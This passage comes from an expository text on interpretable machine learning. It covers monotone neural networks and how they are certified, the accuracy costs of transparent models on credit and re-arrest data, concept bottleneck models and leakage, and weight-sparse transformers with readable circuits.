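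A monotonicity constraint can thus require a much larger network even when the true function is monotone. Non-negative weights force every intermediate result to be monotone, as well as the final output, and some monotone functions are far easier to compute using intermediate results that aren't. Nobody has shown that credit risk is such a case, and the theorem covers only networks whose error is small on every possible input. It also doesn't apply to networks that mix positive and negative weights and are monotone only as a whole. Those networks might be compact, but somebody has to show that they are monotone.

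### Penalties and certificates

The simplest way to train such a network is to leave its structure alone and penalise slopes with the wrong sign, as *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposes. Liu and colleagues use the penalty

$$R(f) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_{i} \max\left(0,\, -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where the sum covers the features that should raise the output. A rising slope costs nothing and a falling one costs its square. Training can check only a finite sample of inputs, so a dip may survive between them or in a region far from the data.

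Spot checks can miss these dips too. Liu and colleagues used a penalty to train a network on the COMPAS re-arrest data, where predicted risk should rise with four counts of past offences. For one person, the risk moved in the right direction when they varied each count separately, but some combination of equal or lower counts gave a higher risk than the person's own record. Varying each count separately missed this because the combination changed more than one count at once.

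To rule out every dip, Liu and colleagues search for the smallest slope anywhere. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a unit contributes to the slope only when it is on. If $a_j$ is unit $j$'s weight in the final sum and $w_{ji}$ its weight on feature $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j} a_j\, w_{ji}\, z_j \qquad \text{with } z_j = 1 \text{ if unit } j \text{ is on and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

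Suppose a model's output is $3\,\text{ReLU}(\text{debts} - 20) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\text{debts} - 50)$. The slope is 0 below 20, 3 between 20 and 50, and 1 above 50. A slope of −2 would require the second unit to be on while the first is off, which is impossible. The model is therefore monotone despite its negative weight, but proving this requires working out which combinations of on and off units can occur.

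With 100 units there are, in theory, about $10^{30}$ combinations. Liu and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it by branch and bound, the method RiskSLIM uses for scorecards. The solver can stop early once it has proved that no slope is negative. If it finds a negative slope, they multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again. Checking 100 hidden units took less than four seconds, but they say that exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables. For deeper networks they check two layers at a time, which is enough to prove monotonicity but stricter than necessary. In four of their certified networks, between 28% and 43% of the paths from a constrained feature to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights would not have certified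 these networks.

Wurm explains why it is hard to check that a network is monotonic. A network can be flat everywhere except for a dip at inputs that solve a logical puzzle, so proving that it has no dip means proving that the puzzle has no solution. The problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Wurm concludes that it is reasonable to build monotonicity into a network from the start.

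Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, impose monotonicity without restricting the signs of the weights. They limit the size of the weights so that the network's slope in each feature stays between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, then add $\lambda x_i$ for every feature that should raise the output. The total slope in those features then lies between 0 and $2\lambda$ everywhere, including far from the training data. The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this design to decide which particle collisions to record. An ordinary network rejected some particles for travelling unusually far before decaying, although physicists want to keep such outliers. The monotone version keeps them but misses a few percent more of the relevant particles overall.

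Other checks are much easier when a model is monotone. Suppose the lender wants to know the range of risks for incomes between $30,000 and $40,000 and debts between 20% and 30%. The lowest risk is at the highest income and lowest debt, and the highest risk is at the lowest income and highest debt, so two runs of the model give the answer. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* trains networks with constrained signs so that verification takes less computation. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the same idea to systems that change over time, such as traffic, where more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. By checking the edges of a limited number of regions, they certified the safety of a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. They assume that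 the system is monotone, so the certificates do not prove it.

### The measured cost in credit scoring

Most benchmarks of monotone neural networks compare monotone methods only with each other, so they can't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. On the COMPAS data, for instance, Sartor and colleagues report accuracies from 67.8% to 69.5% for nine monotone methods but give no figure for an unconstrained network. Liu and colleagues did compare constrained and unconstrained networks, using networks that distinguish handwritten digits and constraining the effect of two internal units. The two kinds were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, and the constrained networks did better on images altered to cause errors.

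The best evidence on lending comes from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, in which Koklev (2025) trained boosted trees with and without constraints on five credit data sets, using three software libraries. The table shows how much worse the constrained models scored, as a percentage of the unconstrained score, averaged over the libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

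| Data set | Records | Features constrained | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 1,050,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On the two largest data sets, the constraints barely reduced performance. In a few cases they improved it. With the CatBoost library, they raised the AUC on the German data by 0.5%, though with only 300 test cases this could easily be chance. They also improved the Brier score on Lending Club by a small but statistically significant 0.2%. A correct constraint can help because it stops a model from learning dips that are only noise.

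The Polish data are the exception, especially for the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a data set of that size. Some of the assumed directions may instead have been wrong. Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed, which multiplied the loss in AUC by between 7 and 101 on the three largest data sets, but only by 1.6 on the Polish one. If the original directions had described Polish companies well, reversing them should have done more damage. Five data sets are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

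Constraining features in the wrong direction was by far the most damaging mistake. On Give Me Some Credit, reversed constraints reduced the AUC by 21.2%, compared with 0.2% for correct constraints. Koklev therefore recommends constraining only features whose direction is well supported, and leaving unconstrained those such as age, where risk may fall and then rise again.

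## Must a transparent model be less accurate?

On most of the credit data sets Koklev studied, requiring monotonicity reduced accuracy only a little, but the constrained models were still boosted trees that nobody could read. A readable model needs tighter restrictions, such as a limit of seven leaves or one curve per feature. Breiman expected such restrictions to reduce accuracy, but Rudin denies that they have to.

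### What a restriction does to error

Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the class of models that a training algorithm may choose from, $L(f)$ for a model's error on new cases, and $\hat f$ for the model the algorithm picks. Then

$$L(\hat f) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f) + \Big[L(\hat f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)\Big]$$

The first term is the error of the best model in the class, so removing models from the class can't lower it. The bracket is the extra error from having to choose a model with limited data. Removing models often shrinks the bracket, because the algorithm has fewer chances to pick a model that fits chance patterns in the training records (overfitting).

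Suppose the lender's best possible small tree misclassifies 17% of borrowers, and the best possible forest 14%. Training on only 500 past borrowers might add 2 percentage points of error to the tree and 7 to the forest, so the tree would be more accurate, with 19% error against the forest's 21%. With 50,000 borrowers, the added error might be only 0.2 points for the tree and 1 point for the forest. The forest would then be more accurate, with 15% error against 17.2%.

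In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume that some models have already been marked as interpretable, without defining the term, and ask what happens if training can choose only from those. Accuracy may or may not fall, depending on the data and the class of interpretable models, so learning theory alone can't settle the dispute.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

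Rudin's side has a more specific argument, which concerns the Rashomon set. In symbols, with $\hat L$ for the error on the training data, the set is

$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \big\}$$

where $\hat f$ is now the model with the lowest training error. With $\theta = 0.01$, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call the share of the whole class that belongs to this set the Rashomon ratio. If a great many models are nearly as good as the best, they argue, some of them are probably simple.

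Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that fields like lending, medicine and criminal justice have so many good models because their data are noisy, meaning that the recorded variables don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them later loses her job.

Noise in the outcomes narrows the differences in error between models. Suppose chance reverses the outcome for a share $\rho$ of borrowers, whatever their records. A model whose error was $L$ now has an error of $\rho + (1 - 2\rho)L$. If $\rho$ is 20%, errors of 10% and 20% become 26% and 32%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. Some models that were clearly worse than the best now count as nearly as good.

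Noise also makes it harder to tell from the training data how good a model is. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is $L(1-L)$, which rises from 0.09 to about 0.19 for the better of these two models. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance always rises with this kind of noise, and also with some less uniform kinds. They then show that, with 95% probability, every model whose true error is close to the best satisfies

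$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\ln(20R) + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln(20R)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training records, $R$ is the number of such models and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them. With 5,000 records and a million models, the limit is 2.7 percentage points for a variance of 0.09 and 3.8 points for 0.19.

An analyst who checks her models on held-out records will notice the wider gap and switch to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets and let cross-validation choose the depth of a standard decision tree, noisier data led to shallower trees. Simpler classes tend to have a higher Rashomon ratio, because as trees get deeper, the number of bad ones grows much faster than the number of good ones. The researchers prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and found the same tendency in 19 data sets.

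The last step is to show that some of these many good models are simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats each model as a point in space, with similar outputs placing models close together. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance $r$. A ball of radius $r$ centred on a complex model therefore contains a simple model. If four separate balls of this kind fit entirely inside the Rashomon set, the set contains at least four simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best.

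### Where the argument stops

How much accuracy a simple stand-in loses depends on how noisy the outcome is. Suppose the forest is wrong about a share $\rho$ of applicants of every kind, and a small tree disagrees with it about a share $d$ of them. With only two possible outputs, the tree is right about the disputed applicants whenever the forest is wrong. The tree's error is therefore

$$\rho(1-d) + (1-\rho)d = \rho + d(1-2\rho)$$

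| Outcome | Forest's error | Share on which the tree disagrees | Tree's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, like loan repayment | 28% | 5% | 30.2% |
| Nearly certain, like the content of a photograph | 1% | 5% | 5.9% |

Both trees have 95% fidelity. The first makes about 8% more mistakes than its forest, and the second makes almost six times as many as its forest. The loss in the noisy case is even smaller if the applicants on whom the tree and forest disagree have outcomes close to a coin toss.

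Rudin makes the same distinction. If an image contains a chair, she writes, it always contains a chair, so its label isn't random. On many noisy problems, she says, very complex networks "haven't made a dent" because they can't. She learned this from a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' repair tickets and from cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, another family of complex models, did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

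Much of the argument that transparent models can be as accurate depends on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Rudin and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree can be huge. The single tree that matches a vote of 21 one-question trees, for example, has 705,432 leaves. And no shallow tree comes close to computing parity (whether an odd or even number of inputs are true), however noisy the outcomes are.

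The analyst also has much less reason to give up her complex model if she has far more data. With 500,000 records instead of 5,000, the limits of 2.7 and 3.8 points fall to about 0.25 and 0.36.

Analysts usually can't verify these conditions in advance, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest an easy test. An analyst can train several standard methods, and if they all score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. They also examined 52 public data sets, using trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In every one, training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

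### Credit scores and re-arrest

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released a set of loan records for a competition to explain black-box models. The records have 23 features, and the task is to predict who will default. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. The table gives averages over ten test sets.

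| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The last two are transparent. A tree with seven leaves, which GOSDT found in eight seconds, was right about 72% of the time. An additive model with 11 features and no pairs scored 72.3%. The accuracies in the table vary by about two points between test sets, so their order means little, and no black box has a visible advantage.

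The models score similarly but rely on different columns. When the researchers scrambled a column containing an outside estimate of each borrower's risk, the loss rose by 18% for boosted trees but only 2% for logistic regression. Logistic regression relied most on the share of the credit limit each borrower was using, a column the additive risk model hardly relied on.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a much larger benchmark with far more tuning of each method, also includes the FICO data. Boosted trees had AUCs of 0.797 to 0.799, ahead of logistic regression at 0.786, which reverses the earlier order of those two methods. The EBM, an additive model, scored 0.799. So with careful tuning, the transparent additive model matched boosted trees on these data, but the linear model was slightly less accurate.

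Predicting re-arrest is the other standard example. Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* prints a complete model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. Its three rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

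COMPAS may not be the best that a black box can do, so matching it is a modest achievement. But the monotone neural networks that Sartor and colleagues compared on re-arrest data were right only 68% to 70% of the time, which gives little sign of a hidden pattern that complex models can exploit. There are also many good small trees for the COMPAS data. Rudin and colleagues show the 1,365 best sparse ones, among which a user can look for a tree that also meets other requirements, such as fairness or monotonicity.

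### Comparisons over many data sets

Rudin's group has used both examples to make its case, so broader comparisons are needed to show how typical they are. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched extensively for good settings for each model, which took 68,500 training runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. High accuracy therefore doesn't always require a black box, though black boxes could still be better on some data sets, or slightly better on average.

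*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers many more data sets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, but all sixteen of its methods are transparent. For numerical outcomes, the methods ranked in a fairly stable order, with EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data) at the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, there was no stable order, and measurable properties of the data sets, such as their size or how well a straight line separates the two groups, did not usefully predict which method would perform best.

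A study like this can help someone who has already decided to use a transparent model, but it can't show how much accuracy, if any, that decision gives up, because it tests no black boxes. If sixteen transparent methods score alike on a data set, they may all have reached the limit set by noise, or they may all be missing the same complicated pattern. The study also defines transparency broadly enough to include nearest neighbours, a method that keeps every training record and predicts from the most similar ones.

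### Where additive models stand on TabArena

TabArena does include both kinds of model. It examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51. It tried up to 201 settings for most methods, and evaluated each method with default settings, with the best settings found, and as an ensemble (a weighted combination of models with different settings).

They rank methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, treating each data set as a match. A default random forest is rated 1,000, and a method with a 400-point lead over another wins about 91% of the time. They also report an error gap, which is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, averaged over the data sets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

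| Method | Elo, default | Elo, tuned | Elo, ensemble | Error gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 | 30.6% |

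The EBM now ranks above the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001, but well below boosted trees. Based on the ratings, a tuned ensemble of EBMs should beat a tuned LightGBM ensemble on about one data set in five. A very rough estimate from the error gaps is that the EBM's error is 8% higher than CatBoost's.

Those averages combine two very different situations. On the 30 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, CatBoost had the higher AUC on 17, the EBM on 12, and they tied on one. The median difference was 0.001 in CatBoost's favour, and on 26 of the 30 the two were less than 0.01 apart. Elo ratings don't reflect how small these differences are, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.04.

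For numerical outcomes, however, the EBM's typical error was larger than CatBoost's on at least eleven of the thirteen data sets, and by 8% or more on at least seven. The next table shows a few examples of both kinds. Its last column gives the best result from three early tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that their developers train in advance on many other tables. For a new table, such a model takes the training records and the cases to predict together as input, and predicts without changing its weights.

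| Data set | Measure | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | Best foundation model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Polish bankruptcies | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.846 |
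| Noise from aircraft wings | Typical error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure | Typical error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

The three consumer credit datasets fit Rudin's account well, since an additive model comes within 0.004 of every other model. The last two rows fit it too, though there the additive model is less accurate. The noise of a wing section in a wind tunnel depends on physical quantities such as the wing's angle and the air speed, and little on chance. The EBM's typical error on that data is 45% higher than CatBoost's and 80% higher than the foundation model's.

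The coupon data fit this pattern less well. Whether a driver accepts a coupon is a human decision and presumably quite noisy, yet the EBM trails by almost 0.04. The data come from a paper Rudin co-wrote on readable rule sets. A rule-based model might do better here than an additive one, but TabArena doesn't include any.

The EBM and the linear model are the only methods in TabArena's main table that most researchers would call transparent, and an EBM isn't necessarily small. TabArena therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses by being additive. It has no results for seven-leaf trees or five-line scorecards, which are much easier to follow and may lose more accuracy.

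### The newest foundation models

Early foundation models did best on small tables, and some could not handle large ones at all, but that has changed quickly. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from May, describes a foundation model that beat every other single method on the full benchmark, including tuned ensembles. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that that model's successor reached an Elo of 1,866 in September, and that a version that uses more computation on each prediction reached 1,910 with an error gap of 4.8%. In a November ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), Kumo-Tabular led with an Elo of 1,957 and a gap of 4.4%.

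The EBM's rating was 1,292 in 2025. Ratings shift a little as new methods are added, but if the EBM's is still close to that, TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 96% of data sets. If the EBM's own results haven't changed, its error gap must also have grown, because a new method can only lower the best error on a data set.

These models also affect the argument from noise. Nobody can directly measure how noisy an outcome is. The error of the best model so far gives only an upper limit, and a better model may show that some of the apparent noise was a pattern. On the Polish bankruptcy data, the EBM seems to lose no accuracy compared with CatBoost, but the foundation model, with an AUC of 0.981, ranks a bankrupt company and a surviving one in the wrong order 1.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the EBM. On a set of software defects, the EBM scored 0.736, CatBoost 0.749 and a foundation model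 0.776.

Consumer credit has shown no such jump so far. All the serious competitors on the FICO data in 2025, from random forests to foundation models, had AUCs between 0.793 and 0.801. The models of late 2026 may have exceeded that range, but their higher average ratings are not evidence of this, since a rating can rise through gains on other data sets or through many wins by tiny margins.

### Tuning and the choice of data sets

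With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same rating, 1,202 and 1,206. Tuning and ensembling then add 326 points to LightGBM's rating and only 90 to the EBM's. Choosing the transparent model therefore means almost no loss of performance at default settings, but a clear loss after tuning and ensembling. CatBoost rates higher than both even at default settings, so the size of the loss also depends on which black box the EBM is compared with.

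Ensembling also makes the EBM harder to read. Averaging the scores of several EBMs still gives a sum of curves and heatmaps, possibly with more heatmaps, while averaging their probabilities gives a result that is no longer exactly additive. The tuned EBM without ensembling is a fairer measure of what a reader could inspect, and its error gap is 15.0%.

The choice of data sets can also bias a comparison. Erickson and colleagues found that many data sets in earlier benchmarks were tiny, were images converted into columns, or were generated from artificial formulas. Tiny data sets favour simple models because overfitting is worse on small samples, while images favour complex models. Their benchmark, TabArena, excludes both and requires at least 500 training records.

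TabArena also leaves out data in which the future may differ from the past. This rule excluded 68 of the 119 data sets that met every other requirement. It would often exclude a lender's data, because next year's applicants face a different economy. TabArena's results therefore can't show whether a complex model's advantage would last through a recession.

The properties of a data set may not show whether a complex model would help. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) computed hundreds of properties for each data set and used them to predict whether foundation models or older methods would win in TabArena's results. Predictions using all the properties were right for 76% of data sets, while always guessing the more frequent winner was right for 78%. For neural networks against tree-based methods, the properties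 also did no better than a guess. The researchers suspect that tabular data sets are too varied, or that 51 are too few. They didn't compare transparent models with black boxes, but their results suggest that an analyst who wants to know how much accuracy a transparent model would lose on her own data will have to train both kinds and measure it.

### When one point matters

A measured difference of one percentage point may be due to chance. Suppose the lender tests a small tree and a forest on 1,000 borrowers, and their predictions differ for 80. The forest is right for 45 of these and the tree for the other 35, so the forest is one point more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in ten. With 100,000 borrowers and the same proportions, the split would be 4,500 to 3,500, which chance could not plausibly explain.

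A real difference of one percentage point can be large or small, depending on how much error is left. Going from 72% to 73% accuracy removes about one mistake in 28, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. The number of decisions also matters. For a lender with 10,000 applicants a year, one point means 100 more correct predictions. If each mistake costs $2,000 on average, the forest saves the lender $200,000 a year compared with the tree.

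The lender can then compare that sum with what it would gain from a readable model. Benchmark scores don't measure some of that gain, such as the chance to spot errors in the data or a dangerous pattern like the one for asthma.

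## Can image and language models be built to be transparent?

A lender with loan records can often use a readable model and lose little accuracy. The methods described so far mostly fail on photographs and text, where even Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that tables are easier to model transparently than images. A model can treat a table's columns one at a time because each is a distinct variable and swapping two of them loses no information, whereas swapping the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture.

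The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. An edge, about the simplest feature of a picture, is a place where two neighbouring pixels differ, which is an exclusive-or pattern that purely additive models cannot represent. Adding a term for a pair of pixels could detect one edge in one place, but even a 100-by-100-pixel image has almost 50 million pairs, and if the camera moves slightly, the edge falls on a different pair. Ordinary decision trees do no better, because each split tests a single pixel.

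Words have the same problem. "The flat is warm, not damp" and "the flat is damp, not warm" contain the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word gives both the same total. Language models read tokens, which are often only fragments of words.

Pixels or tokens must be turned into useful features before a readable model can work with them, and so far only large networks do this well. Researchers have tried making the network compute its answer from features that people have named. They have also tried letting it learn its own features while limiting it to so few connections that a person might trace them.

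### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues proposed the standard version of the first idea in 2020, the concept bottleneck model. It has two stages:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; c \;\rightarrow\; y$$

A neural network takes the input $x$ and estimates a list of concepts $c$ that people chose in advance. A second model, often a linear one, predicts the answer $y$ from the concepts alone. Training requires a label for every concept as well as the right answer.

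Suppose the lender accepts houses as security and uses photographs to decide which ones to inspect. Surveyors label several thousand photographs for damaged roofs, cracked walls and boarded windows, and a network learns from these labels to estimate the probability of each defect. A scorecard then multiplies the probabilities by 50 points for the roof, 30 for the walls and 40 for the windows, and the lender inspects any house that scores at least 45. For one house, the network gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the score is 45 + 3 + 0 = 48. A loan officer looks at the photograph and sees that the apparent roof damage is the shadow of a tree. She changes 0.9 to 0, the score falls to 3, and the lender skips the inspection.

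She could correct the mistake without retraining anything, but only the second stage is transparent, so she still doesn't know why the network labeled a shadow as a hole.

The bottleneck also blocks useful information that nobody thought to name, such as whether a garden is overgrown. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Some designs add a side channel that passes unnamed features to the second stage. This can restore accuracy, but the answer may then depend on something the loan officer can't inspect.

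### How information leaks through concept scores

Even a strict bottleneck can let extra information through, which researchers call leakage. If the first stage outputs probabilities, a person would read both 0.90 and 0.93 as "probably a damaged roof", but the second stage can treat them differently. The network might use the second decimal to pass on how expensive the street looks.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains it with a task on handwritten digits, where the model must say whether a digit is odd or even. Suppose the only concepts are "is a three" and "is a four", and all ten digits are equally common. Correct yes-or-no answers settle the matter for threes and fours. The other eight digits are half odd and half even, so the best possible accuracy is

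$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

A model that uses probabilities can do better, because a seven may look slightly more like a three than an eight does. The concept scores then contain information about the digit's shape beyond what their names describe.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

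where $c$ stands for the yes-or-no concepts, $\hat c$ for the probabilities and $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. In the digit example, the yes-or-no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty for eight digits in ten, or 0.8 bits on average. If the probabilities reduce this to 0.5, the leakage is 0.3 bits.

Leakage makes corrections unreliable. When the loan officer changes the roof score to 0, she also erases whatever else the network had stored in it, so the second stage may give a worse answer even though her correction was right. High accuracy does not rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that predict concepts and answers about equally well but leak different amounts. To detect leakage, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier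 on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that the labels do not.

An analyst can round the scores to 0 or 1 and train the two stages separately. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), this makes a model much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate. Some of the leakier models' accuracy presumably came from the leakage.

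A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-to-answer leakage of 0.052 for the standard design, 0.108 for a probabilistic design and 0.002 for an energy-based design. The energy-based model scores lowest because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts can't leak information into the answer.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that other recent designs bypass their concepts because both stages are linear. Suppose a large vision network summarises each photograph as a list $h$ of 512 numbers. If the concept scores are $Ah$ and the answer is a weighted sum of them, then the answer is

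$$B(Ah) = (BA)h$$

With 512 or more concepts that don't duplicate each other, training can make $BA$ any matrix. The model can then be as accurate as an unrestricted linear model on $h$, even with randomly chosen concepts. Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear layer between the concepts and the answer so that accuracy depends on whether the concepts are relevant.

Prototype networks don't need named concepts. ProtoPNet, which Rudin's group introduced in 2019, compares patches of a new image with patches from training images and adds up the weighted similarities. It might classify a bird as a cardinal because the bird's head resembles the head in one stored photograph and its wing resembles the wing in another. The sum is easy to read. But the network measures similarity between its internal descriptions of the patches, so a person may see two heads and not know whether the network matched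 their colour, their shape or the branch behind them.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

For a language model, a person would need to label a vast number of concepts across an enormous amount of text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, automated this work at the company Guide Labs. They used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens. In a small test, people rated how well names fitted lists of characteristic words. Machine-generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

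The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights. Just before it scores possible words, it splits its internal state into named concepts, a much larger number of unnamed concepts that it learned by itself, and a remainder. The score for word $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \text{named}_y + \text{unnamed}_y + \text{remainder}_y$$

For the word "mortgage", the concept "home loans" might add 3 points, "formal tone" 0.5, the unnamed concepts 2 and the remainder 0.5, for a total of 6. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept directly, without retraining the model.

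The sum is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so its exactness is not evidence that the concepts are good. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the share of the score that passes through the concepts, which averages 87.6%. But this share counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. In the "mortgage" example it would be 5.5/6, or 92%, although the concepts a person can read supply only 3.5/6, or 58%.

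To limit leakage, they replace the model's concept scores with the correct labels throughout early training and some of the time after that. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size, but those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so part of the gap may come from less training. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them. They concluded that the concepts reduce performance only slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with model size. This is encouraging, but the components that handle concepts make up about 89% of a 10-million-weight model and only 4% of Steerling-8B. This put the smallest concept models at a special disadvantage, which makes the trend look better than it may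 be for larger models.

The readable sum is only the last step. The layers that compute how strongly each concept applies are an ordinary network, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but resemblance doesn't prove that those passages caused the output.

### Holding most weights at zero

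In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inner layers readable too. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers trained transformers, the usual kind of language model, in which nearly all the connections have a weight of zero, hoping that a neuron with few connections would have to do one recognisable job.

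Training starts with all the weights in use. After every update, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as the first half of training proceeds, ending at about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the algorithm still calculates an update for it. Like a limit on the number of terms in a linear model, and unlike the lasso, this method doesn't shrink the remaining weights. The networks also set three-quarters of their internal activations to zero at each step.

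Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double.

To find out how a model does a task, they looked for the smallest part of it that still works, called a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and the non-zero weights that connect them. Every node gets a switch, and switching a node off freezes it at its average value on ordinary training text. The algorithm then minimises

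$$\text{error on the task} + k \times (\text{number of nodes left on})$$

where $k$ sets the price of a node. A switch is either on or off, so it has no slope for training to follow, and the algorithm uses a smooth curve in its place when calculating updates. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well overall. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues froze only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the network running, and the model failed at the task.

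### One circuit from start to finish

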